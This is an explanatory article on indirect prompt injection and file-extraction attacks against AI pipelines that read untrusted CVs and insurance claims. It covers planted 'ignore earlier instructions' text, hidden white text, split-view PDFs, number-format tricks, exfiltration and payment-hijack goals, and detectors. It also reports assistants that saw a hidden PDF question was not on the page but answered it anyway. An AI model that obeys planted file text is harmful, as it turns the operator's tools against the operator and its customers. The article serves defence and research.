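# Security risks of AI pipelines that process untrusted files at scale

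## What is an AI ingestion pipeline, and why can a file give it instructions?

An AI ingestion pipeline is software that automatically receives files, converts them to text or images, passes them to a language model and uses the model's output. An insurer might use one for claims, a recruiter for CVs and a software company for bug reports. Organisations build these pipelines because files arrive faster than staff can read them, so often nobody has read a file before the model processes it.

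Many of the files are untrusted, meaning that an outsider wrote the content or could have altered it. An outsider can therefore put a payload in a file, which is content intended to make the pipeline do something its operator did not intend. Some payloads are code aimed at the software that opens the file. A planted instruction is a payload made of ordinary text, and it succeeds when the model follows it as if the operator had written it.

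### From upload to decision

Suppose a recruiter advertises a job and two thousand people apply. Each candidate uploads a CV through a web form, and the pipeline saves the file and puts it in a queue. At this point the software has little information about the file beyond its name, its size and who the sender claims to be.

Next, software called an extractor converts each file, such as a PDF or word-processor document, into text or, for the many language models that accept them, images. It may run character recognition on a scan or render each page as a picture. Its output can differ from what a person would see on screen. For example, white text on a white page is invisible to a human reader, but an extractor that ignores colour will pass it to the model with everything else.

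Then the pipeline calls the model. A language model is a program that takes text and builds an answer one piece at a time by computing what is likely to come next. The pieces are called tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The input text is called the prompt. In the recruiter's pipeline, the operator wrote part of the prompt, a standing request to score the CV against the job requirements, and the candidate wrote the rest, the CV itself. The software joins the two and sends them to the model together.

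Some pipelines only use the model's answer, while others also give the model tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search records, send email or run code. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a set format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt for the model's next step. An agent is a language model that can call tools and choose its next step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with models that take one input and return one output. An agent keeps a record of earlier steps, plans several steps ahead and can change things outside itself through tools that range from web browsers to payment services. A component's privilege is what it is technically able to read, change or send, and an agent usually has much more privilege than a model that only returns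 a score.

The pipeline then stores the score and summary in a database, sometimes with the extracted text. If that text enters a retrieval corpus, a store from which software fetches passages to help answer later questions, the candidate's words can appear in a prompt months afterwards. Finally, the recruiter opens a ranked list and invites the top twenty, or the system sends the rejections automatically. Either way, most of the CVs are never read by a person.

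### Two authors, one stream of text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, uses a recruitment system of this kind to explain the problem. In its example, a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application for interview. The operator meant the CV to be data for the model to assess, but if the model complies, it has treated part of that data as an instruction.

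The recruiter can easily tell their own words from the candidate's, but little of that difference remains by the time the model starts work. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that everything in a prompt becomes one list of integers, including any punctuation a developer adds to mark off the untrusted part.

Developers of current models try to label each part of the input with role tags, special markers that show whether a passage comes from the operator's standing instructions, the user or a tool. Model makers also publish rules for ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction a level of authority, which the model should use to decide between conflicting instructions. The first version of the Model Spec, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes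 in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, covers the CV case almost exactly. Under that version, the model should assume that file attachments contain untrusted data and treat any instructions in them as information.

But this rule depends on the model following it, because no other software enforces it. An operating system blocks a user without permission from opening a protected file, and nothing written in the file name can change that. A language model has no equivalent check between reading a sentence and acting on it. Training can make the model much more likely to follow the rule but can't guarantee that it will.

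*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* provides some direct evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on passages whose style and tag disagreed. Text that sounded like a user's request registered internally as a user's request, even when its tag marked it as outside content. Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data (send private data somewhere the attacker can read it), the success rate was 2% where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The tags therefore do affect the model, but they compete with cues that the file's writer controls.

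### How the attack got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage and instead obeyed an order inside it. The next day, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security flaw and proposed the name "prompt injection". He has since said that he named the attack but did not invent it. A Twitter user had used the same phrase that May, the month in which Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably.

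In those early cases the attacker was the person typing. A pipeline has no such person, but it can still be attacked through the content it processes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion software and test applications they had built on GPT-4. The attacker needs no direct access to the victim's system and can leave text where the system will pick it up, on a web page or in a document collection, or send it by email. One route they list is a message that an automated spam filter reads, and such a filter is a simple ingestion pipeline. They compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's program, and noted that the attack requires less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine-learning systems.

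Indirect prompt injection can be confused with jailbreaking and with ordinary malware. It uses the content an application handles to turn that application against its own operator or users. Jailbreaking, as Willison uses the word, is an attempt to get past the safety rules built into a model. A planted instruction also differs from ordinary malware, which is code that a computer executes, because it is plain language that does nothing until a model acts on it.

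### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the word "injection" because the flaw resembled SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor types in a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL in the username field can get the database to run it. Attackers have used this method for nearly thirty years to read, alter or delete whole databases.

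Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately, so the visitor's text can't change the command's structure. Even if the visitor types a command, the database only looks for a user with that name. David C points to the same logic in some ARM processors, which tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the separation in hardware.

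Willison first hoped for a parameterised prompt, with the instruction in one field and the untrusted text in another. A reader told him that one OpenAI model already worked this way, and that it still followed instructions in the field for untrusted text. The interface separated the two fields, but the model did not reliably treat them differently. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language model architecture of the time.

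David C's argument explains why. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data, and it handles the two differently. Parameterised queries work by enforcing that existing distinction. A language model performs a single operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far, so it processes the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV in the same way. Developers can scan for suspicious text, train the model to favour real instructions or mark the untrusted passage more clearly. David C sees all these methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He accepts that they make attacks less likely to succeed, but concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

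That "may" is right because the argument describes models as people build them now. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tests a different design. In a standard model every token has one embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it, so the word "approve" enters the model in the same form whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. In the *ASIDE* design, a token with embedding *e* enters as *e* if it belongs to an instruction and as *Re* if it belongs to data. *R* is a fixed rotation that splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding software controls which tokens are rotated, and nothing a candidate writes in a CV can change that.

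This is the closest thing to a parameterised prompt in the research discussed so far, and it helps. On one test of indirect injection, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%, without any training on attacks. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The rotation gives every token a trustworthy label, but unlike a database with a parameterised query, the model has to learn what to do with the label, and it does not always do it.

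### The confused deputy

David C suggests classing prompt injection as a "confused deputy" flaw rather than a code-injection flaw. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into a runnable program, kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

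Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both its operators and the customer, and couldn't indicate which it was using when it tried to open a file. He favoured using a capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would then have to supply a key with the request, and he doesn't have one for the billing file.

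An agent that reads CVs is in the same position as the compiler. It has the recruiter's privileges, such as searching records or sending email, and it reads text from people who have none. Hardy could fix his compiler because each request to open a file had one identifiable source, which a programmer could make the compiler specify. A model's request to send an email depends on the whole prompt, and there is no reliable way to tell from the request whether the recruiter or a candidate caused it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that, while a classical confused deputy has a bug that can be fixed, the operator of a language model has to assume that confusion will sometimes happen and plan for the damage, which at worst equals what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

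David C fears that as companies build language models into most of their software, they will face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection. That flaw came to light in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Developers eventually adopted better defaults, and the attack is now rare. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a working fix for SQL injection was already available in 2010. An operator with a CV pipeline today can only make a successful prompt injection less likely and limit what the model can do when one succeeds, for instance by giving it no more privilege than the stranger who sent the file.

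## Who would plant a payload, and what could it achieve?

A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claim files a month. For each file, an agent summarises the claim, looks up the customer's policy and drafts a payment, which a claims handler approves or rejects. Real insurers can already buy similar software. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026) describes AI agents scanning claim documents at a scale no human team could match. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covers a CLARA Analytics product for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, described as "an end-to-end AI workforce".

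The agent in the example only drafts payments, because the people who run claims departments prefer to keep the decisions, as Davis (2026) reports in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*. But if handlers spent three minutes on each draft, the approvals would take 5,000 hours a month, the working time of more than thirty people, so many approvals will probably be quicker.

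| Stage | Where an outsider's words enter | What the stage can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The claimant uploads a form, photographs, a garage's repair estimate and perhaps a doctor's letter | The file store and the queue |
| Extraction | The extractor opens each file and turns it into text or images | The computer it runs on and anything that computer can connect to |
| Summary | The claim text enters the agent's prompt | The claim record, which the handler reads |
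| Policy lookup | The claim text is still in the prompt, and the policy record adds details the customer once typed in | Every customer's policy record, because the search tool accepts any policy number |
| Payment draft | The claim text is still in the prompt | The payee, account number and amount on the draft |
| Storage | The claim text and summary go into a retrieval corpus of past claims | The prompts for later claims that resemble this one |

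The claimant's words enter the prompt at the summary stage. *IterInject* (2026) models an agent as choosing its next action at step *t* from the context *c*<sub>t</sub> = (*τ*, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t−1</sub>), where *τ* is the agent's instruction, each *a* is an earlier action and each *o* is the result of that action. The attacker writes one of these results, in this case the claim text. That text stays in the context for every later step, so it can affect the policy search and the payment draft as well as the summary.

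### What the attacker controls, knows and sees

A threat model sets out what a defender wants to protect and what an attacker can do. The insurer wants to protect its customers' private data, the correctness of its decisions, control over its agent's actions, and the availability of the service. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts the harm from indirect prompt injection into losses of privacy, integrity and availability, and treats a hijacked agent as a loss of integrity. The insurer has reason to list control over the agent separately, because staff can correct a bad summary but may never recover a payment made by a hijacked agent.

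The attacker controls only the file. *CounterSteer* (2026) specifies that the attacker can't change the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions or the model's settings, and can't run code on the servers. (A payload aimed at the extractor is an attempt to gain the ability to run code, starting from the same position.) The attacker may not control the whole file. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the attacker's text as one part of the outside content the agent reads (*M*<sub>a</sub> ⊂ *X*<sub>e</sub>). A claim could contain a truthful form, genuine photographs and one altered repair estimate.

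Researchers disagree about how much to assume the attacker knows. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes the attacker knows nothing about the application, including which model it runs on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) assumes full knowledge of the system's design, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It treats as separate questions whether the attacker has access to the model's internals or can only send it queries, and whether the attacker knows the exact task and surroundings, down to file names.

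It is safer for the insurer to assume that an attacker knows the pipeline's design but not the contents of the records. Vendors advertise their products, former employees talk, and a claimant can learn a lot about the process by making an honest claim first, though they wouldn't learn another customer's policy number in any of these ways.

The attacker can observe less afterwards. *IterInject* lets its attacker watch the agent's visible actions and their results, but not the model's internal workings. A claimant sees only a letter, a payment or a request for more documents, perhaps weeks later. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and suggests that operators watch for failed tool calls as a sign of an early-stage attack. That works if the attacker practises on the insurer, but one who knows which model the insurer uses could practise on a copy elsewhere,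 and the insurer's logs would then show only the finished version.

### Who has a reason to do it

Insurance claimants who want a larger payment and job applicants have the easiest access, because the insurer or employer asks them for a file. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources for planted instructions, which found 48 that promoted a job candidate. Litigants have a similar motive, and *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) notes that white-on-white text has turned up in a US court filing. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) warns investigators that a source may try to keep certain names or contradictions out of an AI summary. These people generally want one decision to go their way. Their names are often on the file, so they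 have something to lose if a reader finds the planted text.

A criminal can use a false name and try again. Some are already trying to make money this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Criminals don't need to write the text themselves. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) describes sellers on closed forums advertising prompt injection tools by subscription. These advertisements are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the tools work.

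State services could want an insurer's records for the addresses and medical histories in them, but the public evidence of state-linked planting concerns attempts to hide malware. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports the security company ESET's finding that a group attacking a target in Ukraine put text on a dangerous subject in a malicious script, hoping that an AI system examining the script would refuse to continue. "Russia-aligned" is a judgement about whose interests the group serves and doesn't establish that a government employs it. The method also isn't limited to states. It had appeared that June in software packages from a wave of supply-chain attacks, and researchers had linked earlier rounds of those attacks to a criminal group.

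Many people who plant instructions aren't targeting insurers. Khodayari and colleagues traced 78% of the instructions they found to the website's own operator. Of the 15,387 instructions, about 4,100 were meant to stop models from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make automated visitors reveal that they were automated. Some job-application forms include an instruction to catch applicants who let an agent fill in the form. These site owners are mostly targeting web crawlers, but if a claimant attaches a saved page from such a site, the text could end up in the insurer's prompt.

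That claimant would be an honest sender with a contaminated file. The same thing could happen if someone had tampered with the garage's estimate template, or if the text had spread from another document, a route that En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) explores in Microsoft Word. Checking the sender's identity would not help, because the sender is who they claim to be. The test in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* is whether a source has the authority to direct the system. The garage has no such authority, so the system should no more obey its estimate than a fraudster's. Chu likewise puts content from an agent's surroundings at the bottom of the order of trust, below the developer, the operator and the user.

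### A payload that waits

Someone who plants a payload does the work beforehand, unlike the many intruders who work directly on the victim's system and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. The insurer's own software later collects the file, opens it and gives it to the agent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares planted web pages to traps, because the text sits there until an agent happens to read it.

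A payload could sit in a file for a long time before it takes effect. Suppose an insurer receives a claim containing a payload in March, a handler settles the claim by hand, and the file is archived. The following year, the insurer runs a new agent over the archive to look for fraud. The agent did not exist when the payload was written, but it now reads the payload and could act on it with whatever privileges the agent has. So the insurer can't assume an old file is safe just because nothing happened when it arrived, and giving an agent a new tool changes the risk from every file the agent might still read.

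A second kind of delay begins after the model has read the text. Chu classifies attacks by the gap between a payload's arrival and its effect. In the simplest class, both occur in a single model call. In another, the agent stores the payload in one session and acts on it in a later one. The first session then shows an ordinary write to memory and the second an ordinary read, so neither shows the whole attack.

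Once an attacker has prepared a payload, it is also easy to reuse. They could send the same claim file to fifty insurers with barely more effort than sending it to one, and at 100,000 files a month even a low success rate might be enough. Reuse is already the norm on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of planted instructions and that one template appeared on 1,018 hosts.

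A prepared text is convenient for the attacker, but it can't react when the agent does something unexpected, and the attacker has to guess how the insurer's tools work when writing it. An investigator can also examine the text afterwards if the insurer keeps the original files.

### Five goals and the privileges they need

What a payload can achieve depends on the pipeline as much as on the attacker. The table sorts the possible goals into five kinds.

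| Goal | Example at the insurer | What the pipeline must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Distort the output | The summary omits that the damage is older than the policy | Read the file and return an answer that a person or program relies on |
| Leak data | Another customer's details reach the sender | Read private data and get some of its output to the attacker |
| Trigger an action | The draft payment names the attacker's account | Call a tool that changes something, with details the model fills in |
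| Persist | The text affects how the agent handles later claims | Write to a store that later prompts draw on |
| Exhaust resources | One file keeps the agent busy for hours | Keep working with no firm limit on time, steps or output |

Distorting the output has the fewest requirements. NIST lists false summaries and suppressed information among the attacks researchers have demonstrated, and neither requires the model to have tools. Even if the insurer removed the policy search and payment draft tools, a planted instruction could still change what the handler reads.

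An agent can leak data only if it can both read private information and send it to someone outside. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) studies an agent that can do both, where the attacker tries to make it email personal information it saw during its task. The insurer's agent can read every policy, but it has no tool for sending messages. Data would therefore leak only if another part of the business passed the agent's words to the claimant, for example by copying the summary into a decision letter.

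*CounterSteer* distinguishes two ways an attacker can succeed in manipulating a model's actions. In a tool hijack, the model calls a tool the attacker chooses, with content the attacker chooses. In parameter manipulation, it calls the right tool but puts the attacker's content in one of the fields. *CounterSteer* ranks the hijack as more severe, but that ranking would be wrong for this insurer, because the agent is supposed to draft a payment for every claim.

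A tool call with a changed account number would look routine, and a rule limiting which tools the agent may use would allow it.

A payload can persist only if the system stores it, and the insurer does this by adding each claim to its corpus of past cases. Attacks that exhaust resources succeed mostly because the system lacks limits. NIST notes that a short planted text can instruct the model to perform a long task before answering, instruct it not to use a particular tool, or corrupt the output format so that the next program fails. The last two use few resources but still leave the claim unprocessed. The UAC-0099 script was similarly meant to stop the analysis of one file.

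Disruption is by far the most common of these aims on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues counted 8,894 instructions meant to disrupt or degrade a system, most of them by asking for junk output, against 1,521 meant to improve someone's reputation or visibility and 13 meant to extract data. A criminal who wanted policy records would send the file directly to the insurer, so a survey of public web pages would miss it.

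## What can a file do before the model reads it?

The insurer's extractor opens every claim before the agent reads it. If the extractor has a flaw, a malicious file can exploit it to attack the computer running the extractor. Even if the extractor works as its developers intend, the text that reaches the model can differ from what a claims handler sees.

### Attacks on the extractor

Extractors need a lot of code because file formats are complicated. A PDF can contain fonts, images, forms and scripts, and the extractor has to handle all of them. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a guide from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus notes that forgotten or badly written checks have caused many vulnerabilities in code that takes in data, even when the format looks simple. The guide recommends generating such code automatically from a formal model of the format, but an insurer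 is more likely to install an existing extractor.

Apache Tika is a popular open-source toolkit that extracts text from almost any type of file. Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* lists search indexes, compliance tools and document ingestion pipelines among the systems that use it. On 4 December 2025, the project disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-66516. Allison's (2025) official advisory, *CVE-2025-66516*, names three affected modules.

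| Tika module | Affected versions |
|---|---|
| tika-core | 1.13 to 3.2.1 |
| tika-parser-pdf-module | 2.0.0 to 3.2.1 |
| tika-parsers | 1.13 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 |

The flaw involves XML, a text format for structured data. An XML document can refer to content stored elsewhere, such as in another file or at a network address, and a carelessly written program will fetch it automatically. Tika did this with a kind of XML form that can be embedded in a PDF. Like Hardy's compiler, it used its own permissions for a stranger who didn't have them. ThaiCERT's *Critical XML External Entity (XXE) Vulnerability Found in Apache Tika* (2025) warns that an attacker could reach sensitive internal data this way.

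Apache rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10 in its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025). OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 9.8, and ThaiCERT gives 10. The 8.4 and 9.8 ratings differ only in the route of attack, which Apache classes as local and OSV as over a network. The network rating is the better guide for an insurer that accepts uploads from the public. In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to the MITRE record that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attack would have "total" technical impact, but it recorded no actual attacks.

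An earlier notice of the flaw had pointed to the PDF module, but the faulty code was in tika-core, so some operators thought they had fixed the flaw when they had not. Allison explains that anyone who updated the PDF module without also updating tika-core to version 3.2.2 or later was still vulnerable.

A flaw like this matters more in a pipeline than on one employee's laptop because every file goes through the same program. The insurer might take claims from a web form, an email inbox and a portal for approved garages, with stricter checks on some than others. All three feed the same extractor, so an attacker can use the one with the weakest checks. An attacker who can read the extractor's disk may find other customers' medical letters, and one who gains full control could change the text the agent receives for every later claim. Even a model that never obeyed planted instructions would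 not prevent this, because the attack happens in the extractor, before the model reads the file.

### A $1,000 budget that the model reads as $1,000,000

A file can also mislead a model without attacking anything. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total appears in Excel as $1,000. The cell contains 1,000,000, but its number format displays the value divided by a thousand. Accountants often use this feature to show figures in thousands. Many extractors ignore the format and copy the stored number, so the model reports a budget of $1,000,000 when the person who read the spreadsheet approved $1,000.

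This file has no malicious code, hidden text or planted instruction, so malware scanners and filters for suspicious wording have nothing to detect. The model accurately reports the text it received, but that text differs from what a person sees in the file. Li calls this difference an extraction divergence.

Office files make it easy to create differences between the text an extractor produces and what a person sees in Microsoft Office. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed archive of many linked XML parts, governed by a specification of more than 5,000 pages. An extractor has to choose which parts to include, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and what order to put the content in. Microsoft Office also has to make these choices when it displays the file, and it often makes them differently.

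Li measured those choices in ten widely used open-source extractors, including Tika and Microsoft's markitdown. Li analysed the source code of several file-reading libraries to find places where text can sit, which the study calls channels. Li then put a unique marker string in each channel and checked which markers the extractors returned. In 19 channels, at least one extractor returned text that a person can't see in the normal view. Ten of these were in PowerPoint, five in Excel and four in Word, and they included speaker notes, hidden slides and hidden rows. In 12 more channels, at least one extractor dropped text that a person can see. Eight of those were in Word, where extractors often dropped headers, footers and footnotes.

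Every extractor's output differed somewhere from what a reader of the file would see. Six of the seven that read spreadsheets returned the stored value of one million for the budget. Only Tika, the extractor with the critical flaw, got the budget right. On a test slide, four of the five PowerPoint extractors put the text boxes in an order no reader would follow.

An operator can't solve this by rejecting files with these features, because they are common. In a sample of 2,229 real files, Li found formats that materially changed a displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets, hidden text in 7% of Word documents, footers in 56% of Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations.

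### Five attacks on eight products

Li then built five attacks, none of which contained an instruction to the model. The first put a false claim of security certification where Word does not display it. The second put a pump's maximum safe pressure in a footer and relied on extractors skipping it. The third used the number format. The fourth was a slide that people read as "Contractor indemnifies Client" but many extractors output as "Client indemnifies Contractor". The fifth used a hidden prefix to turn "authorized" into "unauthorized".

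In October 2026, Li tried each attack ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. An attack succeeded if the product gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy. The table lists the products from most to least often misled, with each attack's successes out of ten.

| Product | Overall | Number format | Hidden claim | Hidden prefix | Dropped footer | Slide order |
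|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 86% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Codex | 82% | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 80% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 24% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 22% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and every product failed all ten trials of at least one attack. Failure rates sometimes differed widely between products from the same company. Google's Gemini assistant failed every trial while its Antigravity agent failed 22%, and the gap between Claude and Claude Code was similar. Li attributes this to how each product reads files. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on standard extraction.

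The comparison between assistants and agents isn't exact, because the assistants received only a request to summarise the file, while the agents received a task suited to each document. But a second experiment supports Li's explanation. Li took four of the attacks, leaving out the slide, and gave the extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. All three gave the attacker's version every time, but were right every time when Li replaced the text with an extraction from a clean document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had left those unscaled too, so they added up to the same total.

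Li found the same pattern in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. All the attacks worked with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered from the extracted text alone. None worked with Grok 4.6, because it also had a vision model look at the displayed document.

A claims handler at the insurer would probably notice a payment a thousand times too large, but a missing footer would be harder to catch. If the footer of a repair estimate says that the price excludes parts the owner has already replaced, and the extractor drops that line, the payment can be wrong even if every sentence in the agent's summary is true.

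### PDFs with two versions of the text

PDFs have a similar weakness for a different reason. A PDF stores the shapes to draw on the page separately from the information a program uses to recover the text. This helps people search documents and use screen readers, but the PDF standard doesn't require the two to match. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, use the term "split-view PDF" for a file in which they differ.

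To find out how many ways a PDF can show one text on the page and return another to an extractor, Liu and Ming searched a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for points where programs could reasonably behave differently. They generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through several PDF engines. The engines extracted different text in 72 groups, which Liu and Ming reduced to 25 distinct gaps between the page and the extracted text. Eleven involve text that a person can't see. The other 14 need no hidden text, because the extractor returns different characters from those on the page or puts them in a different order.

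All 16 PDF tools that Liu and Ming tested had some of the gaps. Of the ten that can both display and extract, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with 9, and Pdfium had the most, with 22. In March 2026, they sent test documents to seven commercial AI services with ordinary requests to summarise a story or answer a question. The number of gaps that worked ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4. Of the 169 combinations of service, gap and task that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times out of ten. In 1,260 control runs with the same visible text and no gap, the false content never appeared.

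Those models are now out of date, but a newer model doesn't necessarily help. Three Anthropic models of very different ability had the same 15 gaps, presumably because they shared the software that reads PDFs. GPT-5.4 had 21 gaps through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. An insurer that tests a model through one supplier and buys it through another has not tested the pipeline it will use.

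The insurer also can't count on the model to spot the problem and act sensibly. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with an extra question that existed only in the PDF's text layer. Both assistants noted in their answers that the question was not on the printed page, but solved it anyway. They did ignore some stranger hidden requests, including one for a cryptographic signature. Howard ran each condition only once per assistant, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the results.

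### Catching hidden instructions before extraction

Split views can also carry planted instructions. The file may contain evidence of them, such as white lettering or text placed off the page, that is missing from the extracted text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether a detector could use that evidence. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents and put a hidden instruction in 9,774 of them. The rest were harmless, and many were controls matched to an injected file from the same base document. They put all versions of a document together in either the training set or the test set, so the detector could not succeed by remembering a document.

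The study's best clean result came from a detector that combined a file's structure with its extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of 973 hidden instructions and raised 78 false alarms. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of them.

This doesn't prove that PromptGuard needed the missing structure. The combined detector had a large advantage because it had trained on files from the same generator. Another text-only detector, also trained on those files, got a perfect score, but an audit showed that it had learned telltale phrases left by the generator. Detectors that used structure alone had F1 scores (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.96 for the combined detector.

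The detector was right on 95.9% of the 973 injected files and their 973 matched controls, so it made about 80 mistakes on them. Nearly all the false alarms must have come from the matched controls, about 8% of which it flagged, because it made almost no mistakes on the other harmless files. The insurer's false alarm rate would therefore depend on how many honest claims resemble the controls, which can't be measured with a synthetic test.

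New hiding methods are a bigger problem. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested the detector on a kind of attack they had kept out of training, an acrostic in which initial letters spell out the message. The detector ranked the injected file above its control in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. They did not test scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector. A later section covers how filters that judge only the wording of a text perform against such attackers.

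### Opening files safely

The usual protection against a flaw like Tika's is to run the extractor in a disposable sandbox, an isolated environment that holds one file, has no network access and is deleted when the job is done. A malicious PDF that exploits the extractor there cannot read other customers' files or contact internal addresses. Starting a new sandbox for each file adds to the insurer's processing time. A sandbox can have flaws of its own, and a hijacked extractor can still return any text the attacker chooses, so the rest of the pipeline has to treat the output as untrusted. A sandbox also does not prevent extraction divergence, because an extractor that is working correctly produces the same misleading text inside one as outside.

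Another protection is to rebuild each file in a simpler format. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells such software, describes how this fits the NCSC's pattern for safely importing data. Software transforms a complex file into a simple one, and hardware then verifies the result. The idea is that a checker for a simple format can be small enough to trust. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is phasing out the original pattern in favour of newer ones. The replacement guidance, the NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), is for organisations that expect targeted attacks using previously unknown flaws. It says that a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate the risk.

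Rebuilding a file can remove dangerous code and still leave the model with the wrong text. According to the security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, conversion can make malicious content harmless by separating the data from its presentation. But the number format in Li's spreadsheet is presentation, and discarding it turns $1,000 into $1,000,000. Li also notes that commercial tools that strip active content from Office files would let the attack documents through, because they are valid and contain no active content.

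Dangerzone, a free tool for people who have to open documents from strangers, instead turns each displayed page into pixels inside a sandbox with no network access, then builds a new PDF from those pixels. This removes scripts and invisible text, but also formulas, links and table structure. The pipeline then has to recover the words by character recognition, which makes mistakes. The image may also differ from what the sender saw. Li found that one of two common display engines misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet.

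### Comparing the text with the page

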